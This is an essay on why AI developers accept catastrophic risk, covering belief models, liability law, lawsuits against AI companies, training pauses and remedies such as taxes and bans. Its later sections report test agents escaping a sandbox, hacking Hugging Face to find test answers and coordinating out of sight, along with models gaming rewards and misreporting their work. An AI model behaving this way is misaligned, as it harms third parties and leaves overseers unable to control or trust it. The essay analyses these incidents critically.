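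### The comfort of optimism

People enjoy good things and dread bad ones before they happen. The economists Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), build a model of belief on this fact. A hopeful belief makes people happier while they wait, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. In the model, beliefs settle wherever a person's average well-being over time is highest. With one period of waiting and one in which the outcome arrives, that average is

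W = ½ Ê[U] + ½ E[U],

where U is how good the outcome is for the person, E averages it using the true probabilities, and Ê averages it using the person's own beliefs. People also act on those beliefs, so optimism raises the first half of W and may lower the second.

The main example is an investor who decides how much to put into a risky asset. If the investor slightly overestimates the return, the extra comfort is proportional to the error, but the loss from investing more than the best amount is proportional to the error squared. An error a tenth as large gives a tenth of the comfort and does a hundredth of the damage, so a little optimism usually leaves the investor better off.

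Building AI is closer to a yes-or-no decision, but it involves the same trade-off. Suppose the true risk is 20% and the head of a company counts the loss as 99 times as large as the gain, as the public does. Suppose also that anyone who thinks AI is safe will build it, even if only for the profit.

| | Faces the facts | Believes the risk is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build | Doesn't build: waiting 0, outcome 0, average 0 | Builds: waiting +1, outcome −19, average −9 |
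| A rival will build an equally risky AI anyway | Waiting −19, outcome −19, average −19 | Waiting +1, outcome −19, average −9 |

If this company alone decides whether to build, optimism leads to a disastrous choice, and facing the facts is better. If a rival will build anyway, the outcome is −19 whatever the head of the company believes, so optimism is better because it replaces years of dread with years of hope. Optimism still gives the higher average even when the company's choice makes a real difference, as long as the total risk would be above 10% without the company and 20% with it.

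The model therefore implies that AI company leaders who think the race will go on without them underestimate the danger more than leaders who think the decision is theirs. Brunnermeier and Parker wrote about investing and saving, so this is only a prediction. If it is right, believing that rivals can't be stopped gives a developer a reason to build even when it estimates the risk as high, and also makes a low estimate easier to hold.

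In this model, people are unaware that their interests have biased their beliefs. If asked how likely catastrophe is, developers would therefore answer honestly, but their interests would already have shaped their estimates.

### How denial spreads

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models when denial spreads from one person to another. The members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. After bad news, each can face the facts and stop, or ignore them and carry on. If carrying on still helps the group, as it does when a losing football team keeps running, other people's optimism makes the truth easier to bear, so each member has less need to deny it. If carrying on does damage, other people's denial makes the truth more painful and so more tempting to avoid. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

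Suppose the project's members have received bad news. The project is now worth −2 to each of them if everyone carries on, whereas after good news, which had a 90% chance, it would have been worth 1. A fifth of that result comes from a member's own work and the rest from everyone else's. The effort of carrying on subtracts 0.1, and hope or dread matters 0.3 times as much as the outcome itself.

| | This member faces the facts | This member denies them |
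|---|---|---|
| The others face the facts | 0 | −0.5 in damage and effort, +0.3 in hope: −0.2 |
| The others deny them | −1.6 in damage, −0.48 in dread: −2.08 | −2.1 in damage and effort, +0.21 in hope: −1.89 |

A member does better to be realistic when the others are realists, but to join in the denial when they are deniers, because a realist among deniers has to watch them wreck the project and dread the result. The hope in that second case is only 0.21, because people who know they tend to ignore bad news can't fully trust their own optimism and fall back on the original 90%.

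The same people can therefore settle into a realistic group or a deluded one. More generally, for some strength of hope and dread, both are possible when

(1 − q)(g + d) < kd,

where q is the chance of good news, g is the project's value after good news, d is the damage after bad news if everyone carries on, and k is the share of the result that depends on other people. In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 1.6.

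Bénabou concludes that collective denial is most likely in enterprises whose technology is new and complex and usually pays off but has a small chance of disaster, especially if their members can't easily leave. Denial also tends to spread from leaders to staff, because a leader's mistakes hurt the staff far more than the staff's mistakes hurt the leader.

A frontier developer fits this description well, so the model predicts that its staff will take their attitude to the danger from its leaders, and that unvested shares and a reputation tied to the company will make denial more likely. The model also predicts that very bad news can shock a group out of denial, but can push a realistic group into it if the members' fates are closely tied. An incident like July's escape from OpenAI's test environment could therefore make the staff of one company more realistic about the danger and push the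 staff of another into denial.

Neither model explains why developers in particular would be too optimistic. Ordinary people have even less influence over AI than any company does, so being too optimistic should harm them least. They also can't escape human extinction by changing jobs. Bénabou extends his argument to global warming and other problems that individuals can do little about. If comfort were the whole explanation, the public should be at least as complacent as the developers. To explain why developers would be more complacent, we need something that they stand to gain and the public doesn't, such as profit, fame or the pleasure of the work.

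### Evidence about developers, and about the people who warn

Experiments show that what people stand to gain can change what they believe. Bénabou cites one by Mayraz, who made some participants buyers and others sellers, then paid them to predict the future price accurately. Their predictions still depended on whether they would profit from a high or low price. Because they didn't choose their roles, the roles must have influenced the predictions. Nobody can randomly assign people to run AI companies, so a developer's optimism could be a result of the job or the reason for taking it.

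The evidence about AI developers is much weaker. Field's survey found a link between wanting AI soon and thinking people can control it, but either view could have led to the other. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt cut from a 2018 draft of a research agenda, lists several well-replicated biases that could affect developers. People overestimate how much control they have, grow fonder of things they see often, and believe that misfortune is more likely to happen to others. Software teams also seem prone to stick with failed approaches. These are good reasons to expect bias, but the underlying studies didn't measure anyone's judgement of the risk from AI.

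The 2008 financial crisis suggests that people can fool themselves about a risk even when they stand to lose from it. Bénabou describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that managers in the mortgage-securities business were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell. They apparently believed in the market they had helped to inflate, and had their own money at stake. This weakens the argument some people make that AI developers can't be fooling themselves very badly because they and their families would die with everyone else.

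Amodei has a great deal to gain from building AI, yet he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so self-interest doesn't simply produce low risk estimates among the leading developers either. If his interests distort any of his beliefs, it is more likely the belief that his company makes the world safer. Developer C, which builds an AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe to forestall a more dangerous one, should stop if its rival's AI is equally dangerous. If it wrongly puts the rival's risk at 23%, it builds. That three-point error is easy to make and hard for anyone to correct, because it concerns the inner workings of another company.

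People who work on AI safety can also be suspected of believing what serves their interests, because a high estimate of the risk makes their work seem urgent, attracts grants, and could earn them credit for having seen the danger first. The safety researchers' greater worry in Field's survey could reflect these interests or their expertise.

Brunnermeier and Parker also show how identical people can become biased in opposite directions. In their example, investors with the same information and tastes can bet on or against an asset that has a 75% chance of gaining value. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors put that chance at 82% and bet on the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. By analogy, someone who stakes a career on AI going well and someone who stakes one on warning about it could each come to believe whatever makes their bet look good.

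The analogy is weaker for the person who warns, because nobody would benefit from being right about extinction. A safety researcher's hopeful belief is that the danger is great and that their own work will avert it. Many people have interests on both sides. Evan Hubinger's job at Anthropic matters more if AI is dangerous, but any shares he holds are worth more if the company thrives. Even Coxon, who gave up his shares by resigning, might have gained in other ways. But showing that someone has a motive for an estimate doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

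### Believing a risk without taking it in

Someone can also sincerely give a high estimate and then act as if they had never thought about it. Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of something like this. It differs from disbelief because the person would bet on the estimate, defend it in an argument and perhaps repeat it to a journalist. Brunnermeier and Parker's model cannot represent this, because people in it act on whatever they believe.

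One way to tell whether someone has taken in a risk is to compare how they treat the same odds in different settings. A person who would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, but works on an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone and never asks how to reduce that chance, has probably not taken in the second risk. If the same person had worked out why building the AI was still the best option and pressed hard for every available precaution, we should conclude that they had taken in the risk and accepted it.

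In a September 2026 interview, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said, "You get used to anything." The headline links the remark to the burden of his job, so he may well have meant public scrutiny and long hours rather than the danger of AI. Even if he meant the danger, people can lose their fear of something without forgetting that it is dangerous, as surgeons and pilots do. He also said that he had had almost a decade to get ready, and that "we will not put the world in harm's way" to obtain AI's benefits.

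Altman's actions are better evidence of his beliefs than his mood is. A November lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a 2016 *New Yorker* profile in which he said he prepared for survival partly in case AI attacked people. Such preparations mean that his belief in this danger has affected his private life. OpenAI's pauses in training suggest that it also affects some of his business decisions, though they don't show whether he gives it enough weight.

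### Negligence, recklessness and wilful blindness

Courts have long had to decide how much to blame people for dangers they saw, missed or avoided seeing. The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962, and many US states have drawn on it. Under the code, a person acts recklessly if they "consciously disregard" a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. In civil cases, ordinary carelessness is enough for negligence.

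The difference is therefore whether the person is aware of the risk. A driver who sees a red light and runs it is reckless, while one who misses it because they were looking at their phone is negligent, though the danger to pedestrians is the same.

The law treats people who are wilfully blind to a fact as though they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, without US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the design.

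If the true risk is 20% and a court would consider it unjustifiable, these rules would apply to AI developers roughly as follows.

| What the developer believes and does | Legal category |
|---|---|
| Sincerely puts the risk at 0.5%, on evidence that would have persuaded any careful person | No fault |
| Sincerely puts the risk at 0.5%, because of wishful thinking that a reasonable person would have resisted | Negligence |
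| Puts the risk at 20% and builds | Recklessness |
| Strongly suspects that a model can evade its safeguards, and cancels the test that would confirm it | Wilful blindness |

The developer's values matter in court because a reckless risk must be "unjustifiable". A surgeon who performs an operation with a 20% death rate knowingly takes a substantial risk, but isn't reckless if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to the operation. Developer B could similarly argue that AI's benefits justify the risk, and Developer C could argue that its rival would do worse. A judge or jury would decide whether these claims were true, however sincerely the developers believed them. Someone who admits to a 20% risk but has never felt its seriousness would have little defense on that basis, because legal awareness of a risk doesn't depend on feeling afraid.

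The legal doctrine of wilful blindness covers only some of the self-deception described above. The Supreme Court requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, whereas Bénabou uses the phrase for people who look away without quite meaning to. A developer whose optimism took hold unconsciously would be negligent at most. Anthropic's old policy of pausing if a model proved too dangerous gave the company a reason not to notice the danger, but to establish wilful blindness, a plaintiff would also have to show that someone suspected the truth and acted to avoid confirming it.

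As a result, the law treats a developer that has persuaded itself the risk is 0.5% more leniently than one that faces the evidence, estimates 20% and takes the same action. This is a defensible way to assign blame, since most people think it is worse to endanger others knowingly, but it also gives developers another reason to be optimistic.

### Leaders' warnings as evidence

A plaintiff usually has to prove awareness from emails and testimony, but AI leaders have published their views for years. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predict countless court fights over AI with "a historic paper trail to tap". Courts generally allow a party's own words as evidence against it, and a chief executive's words can usually count as the company's.

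On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. No court had ruled on the case by November 13.

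Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs say the companies "know" there is no reliable way to control their systems. As evidence, they quote Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world, Amodei's 25% figure, Musk's warning of "civilization destruction" and Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need for humanity to keep control of superintelligence.

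Plaintiffs can generally win under California's Unfair Competition Law without proving what a company knew or intended, but nuisance claims can depend much more on what the company knew. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. If a court applied similar reasoning in this case, the leaders' quotations would become central evidence of what their companies knew.

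The quotations vary in quality as evidence of what the leaders knew. The complaint says that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to their creations causing extreme devastation, up to the death of everyone on the planet. But Amodei's 25% isn't specific to Anthropic's AI or to extinction, Altman was probably joking, and Zuckerberg gave no odds. Together, the quotations are good evidence that the leaders were aware of a serious danger, but much poorer evidence of how large it is, because an executive's guess isn't a measurement. They also don't show that the danger is unjustifiable.

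The plaintiffs face other obstacles. California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say that AI's dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers said "not so fast" to the idea of suing before a disaster happened.

Even if this case fails, it could make developers less candid. Suppose two chief executives privately put the risk at 20%. One says so in an interview, while the other says only that safety is a priority. After an accident, plaintiffs can quote the first, who may face extra damages because California allows them for some forms of conscious disregard of others' safety. A leader who sincerely says the risk is zero gives plaintiffs no such quotation. Supporting a slowdown has legal risks too. Bot Mutiny mentions a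 separate lawsuit that accuses several developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

Lawyers will probably respond by advising executives not to put a number on the risk, and perhaps by discouraging staff from writing estimates in emails or running surveys that would record them. That would deprive outsiders of some of the best evidence about why companies accept the risk, and could leave the companies less well informed too. Silence would still carry some legal risk. Securities law penalizes companies that hide serious risks from investors, and an executive who reassured the public while expressing fear in private messages would look far worse in court than one who had been open from the start.

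American law already protects one kind of useful behaviour from this problem. If a landlord repairs a broken stair after someone falls, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. No equivalent rule prevents a chief executive's public statement that their product might kill everyone from being used as evidence against them.

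## Whether better evidence changes what developers do

Better evidence ought to correct a developer's low estimate of the risk, whether that estimate comes from an honest mistake or from wishful thinking. In the running example, convincing evidence that the risk is 20% would stop Developer A but not Developers B and C, which already believe the risk is that high.

Developer A would stop even if the evidence didn't raise its estimate all the way to 20%. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming divided by how likely it would be otherwise. Developer A's estimate of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199, and its threshold of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so a ratio slightly above 2 is enough to stop it. Developer B's estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and its threshold of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so a ratio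 above 1.33 would stop it too. Evidence can therefore change Developer B's decision, but only if it shows that the danger is greater than the public thinks.

Developer C is the hardest to stop this way. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 raises its estimate for its own AI from 20% to 27%, but also raises its estimate for the rival's AI from 30% to 39%, so it still builds. To change its mind, C needs evidence about the difference between the two companies, such as evidence that the rival's safeguards are as good as its own.

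### Tests, reports and inspectors

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system, or how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat or lie. It lets developers observe what one model did instead of arguing about what AI might do. A test that finds no problem is usually weaker evidence than one that finds a problem, because the testers may have missed something. Anthropic concedes that it still struggles to reliably identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

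In a risk report, a company describes its test results and safeguards and argues how much danger remains. Critics can dispute particular steps in the argument, but the company chooses the evidence and the conclusion, and the conclusion may be reassuring. In August 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

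Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer, where they could check such claims. In his September essay, he compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine both the training process and the finished model, and report incidents. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. If its rivals did the same, evaluators could also supply the evidence that a company like Developer C needs most. In some race models, however, knowing more about rivals makes everyone less careful.

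METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates their intentions, and to investigate the worst cases in depth. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of such incidents at all the major AI companies. Good investigators also ask why the agent did it, because breaking out of a test to cheat on it poses a different danger from breaking out to avoid a shutdown. Evidence of the first may not do much to persuade a sceptic who doubts that agents would do the second.

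### Eight weeks of argument

Another approach is to bring together people who disagree and find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with exceptionally good forecasting records, and half were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts.

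| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
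| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median risk estimate fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 percentage points, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Both before and after the eight weeks, someone with the public's median threshold of 1% would have chosen to build if they accepted the sceptics' estimate and refused if they accepted the concerned group's.

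Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

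These participants may have been unusually hard to persuade. The organizers picked them because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped find the concerned group. Their responses don't show how a typical engineer at a frontier developer would react to eight weeks of argument.

The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions due to be answered by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected even a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

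That low figure is an average over both possible answers, so it can be low even if a surprising answer would change the estimate a lot. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and sees a 10% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities. The sceptic will raise the estimate to 1% if METR finds them and lower it to about 0.02% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.12%, as it must be for anyone who reasons consistently. Yet the unlikely finding would raise the estimate about eightfold, to the public's threshold. Theory didn't persuade the real sceptics, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

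The two groups wanted different evidence, however. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that harmfully seeks power. A result that reassured one group might not interest the other. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so a few respected converts might change more minds than another test would.

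Most of the questions will not have answers until 2030. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament that preceded the study found that superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. The other experts had also underestimated progress. This makes the sceptics' date of 2450 look less plausible, but it doesn't contradict their view that extinction is unlikely, since they already expected very capable AI this century.

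Some disagreements about AI risk would remain whatever the tests showed. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides the premises behind these debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Experiments can settle factual questions and sometimes causal ones, but not whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to succeed humanity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

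In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI came close to the demonstration that the sceptics had asked for. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

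Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. A few agents declined to join the attack, and some wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical.

These numbers come from an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators report working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focusing mostly on one week in July. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Six days is a short time to understand 1,200 agents, but it's far more access than outsiders usually get.

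*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the investigators thought the agents were trying to get a high test score and had no longer-term plan. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will ignore limits to complete a task, and weaker evidence that they want power for its own sake. Yann LeCun could accept all these facts and still blame badly designed sandboxes. Amodei, who accepts them too, worries that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

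OpenAI's admission of its part on July 21 also prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It already had the records but had not searched them for such incidents.

### What the companies did next

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The reasons it gave were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power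 as the monitored models.

Anthropic said on August 14 that it had no need to pause its most capable models, but disclosed on August 31 that it, too, had paused some work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a halt to outside hacking tests of unreleased models and a break of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning. Most of this work had resumed by August 31. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first concerned a general pause and the second concerned particular tests and training environments. But anyone who read only the first would have underestimated how much the incidents had changed Anthropic's conduct.

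On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without permission. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. Customers also don't want a model that misreports its own work, which made the decision less of a commercial sacrifice. OpenAI turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

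Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models, including to alignment. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Landymore notes that the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve later ones is much shorter than the 60 days Amodei has called for.

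| Month | What changed | New evidence | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | The employees' letter; departures of safety staff |
| August | Anthropic discloses pauses in some tests and training | Its own incidents | The employees' letter; OpenAI's pause; plans to sell shares |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Coxon's resignation; plans to sell shares |
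| November | Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | No specific incident | Calls in Washington for new restrictions |

### Evidence or pressure

Developers A, B and C would respond differently to new evidence alone, but in 2026 AI companies also faced pressure from their employees. Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the August pauses were a direct result of the employees' letter. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems had already left. A company can't build much without its researchers, so it might slow down to keep them even if its own estimate of the risk hadn't changed.

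Both companies wanted to look careful to investors before selling shares, but a long delay could send customers to a rival. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after a share sale. The sale raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A cynic would say that Anthropic waited until it had the money. It may also have announced the delay then simply because it had planned to start pretraining in November.

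The best evidence that the companies respond to more than public pressure is what Anthropic did before the summer. In February, it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic described all this only in August, when it had reason to look careful. But if its account is accurate, it acted on private evidence months before the attack on Hugging Face made such problems public. It also had a commercial interest in secure computers and models that don't cheat.

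The companies' responses partly fit the explanation that developers accept catastrophic risk because of differences in belief. When they saw that their models were more dangerous than they had assumed, they took more care. But they continued development throughout. On August 28, ten days after announcing its pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan.

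Developer A would have resumed only if it thought that better safeguards had brought the risk below 1%, while Developer B would have resumed at 20%. Outsiders can't tell which threshold the companies applied, because they did not publish an estimate of catastrophic risk before or after the pauses. Developer B also prefers careful building to fast building, so it would pause to repair a leaky sandbox too. The pauses are good evidence that information changes how companies build, but they provide little evidence about whether it could lead a company to stop building.

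An advance commitment would reveal more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. If a company named the test result that would make it stop, and evaluators then found that result, outsiders could see whether the company acted on the evidence.

### Warnings that come too late

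A developer might promise to keep building until it sees a clear warning, then stop. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and 60% of possible catastrophes would produce such a warning in time. If the developer always heeded the warning, the risk would fall to 8%, which is still eight times the public's threshold of 1%. The risk would fall to 1% only if 95% of possible catastrophes produced a warning in time.

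The developer also has to recognize the warning. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, the people handling a related security problem did not understand what that activity meant, and the tests resumed. The company did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed real flaws in training environments as false alarms. Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder as models advance, so developers may miss warnings more easily as those warnings become more important.

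Progress in safety research can also increase the danger. Suppose Developer B estimates the risk at 30%, above its 25% threshold, so it doesn't build its AI. Then its researchers find a better alignment method that really does cut the risk to 20%. Developer B now builds the AI, and the risk that everyone faces from it rises from zero to 20%. This is a small gain of 0.2 by Developer B's values but a loss of 19 by the public's.

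Similarly, Sam Altman has proposed limits on superintelligence that would rise as confidence in safety measures grows. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified and the public would accept the remaining risk, but an overconfident company would raise the limits too soon. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences are worse when they don't. If so, a company could treat each advance in capability as good news about safety and a reason to continue.

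Evidence that a model is dangerous can also help its developer sell it. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to slow its release, but that the company also promoted Astra as "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity. Such a result gives a safety team a reason to wait, but it also gives a sales team a reason to hurry and rivals who hear about it a reason to catch up.

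## Incentives, binding limits and public decision as remedies

Governments can change what a developer does without changing its beliefs or values. They can charge it for the risk it creates, restrict its rivals or forbid it to build.

Making every developer bear the public's loss of 99 stops Developer B but not Developers A and C, which already count the loss at 99. Developer C stops only if something holds back its more dangerous rival.

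| | Evidence that the risk is 20% | A charge that raises L to 99 | Proof that rivals have stopped | A ban that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Stops | Builds | Builds | Stops |
| Developer B | Builds | Stops | Builds | Stops |
| Developer C | Builds | Builds, unless the charge also stops its rival | Stops | Stops |

Only the ban works on all three developers, so a government that can't tell which kind it faces has a reason to prefer the ban. But the ban also stops a developer that is right to build. If the true risk is 0.5%, stopping Developer A deprives the public of a gain it would have wanted by its own values.

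If Developer C's rival builds for the gain, as Developer B does, a charge can deter C indirectly by stopping the rival, since C would then have nothing to forestall. A charge on C alone would backfire. Paying an expected 19.8 on top of the loss it already counts would lower C's value of building from −19 to −38.8. Because C expects −26.1 if it abstains, it would abstain and leave the more dangerous company to build.

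A limit can also be looser than a ban. A rule against building at a risk above 1% would stop B and C, but its effect on A depends on who estimates the risk, because A would pass if companies assessed themselves.

### Charging for the risk

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm, known as a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. Developer B counts 3 of the public's loss of 99, so the tax has to cover the other 96. At a 20% risk, the tax is 19.2, which turns B's expected gain of 0.2 into an expected loss of 19.

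In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) prefers lawsuits to a tax. He points out that scientists can estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate change, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, by contrast, nobody can say how much one training run adds to the risk, but if a system hurts someone, a court can often find out whose system it was. Legal liability would then make the developer pay.

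No court can collect damages after human extinction, though, and liability becomes a weaker deterrent even for much smaller disasters. An essay by Weil in Noema gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could get. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold its shares, loses no more from a $200 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one.

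Weil proposes that when an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. In his example, a company uses an AI to run a clinical trial. The AI has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million.

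The $2 billion award makes the company bear the whole risk only if such a deployment is certain to end in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times as large. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers don't expect small accidents to precede large ones. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore base the damages on how much the precautions needed to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

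American law would need to change in several ways first. Victims normally have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts don't count "not building the system" as a precaution it should have taken. Weil would replace this with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, as people who blast with dynamite already do. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Courts are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200.

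Liability does little to deter a developer that sincerely thinks an accident won't happen, as Developer A shows. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their models. The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, and the developer has to pay it before anything goes wrong. A developer can't deploy its model if no insurer will offer a policy it can afford and investors won't put up the money instead.

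Lawsuits would still largely fail to address the harm that companies do by speeding up the race, which is the harm that matters most to Developer C. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. No court would hold Meta responsible in that case.

### When a limit works better than a charge

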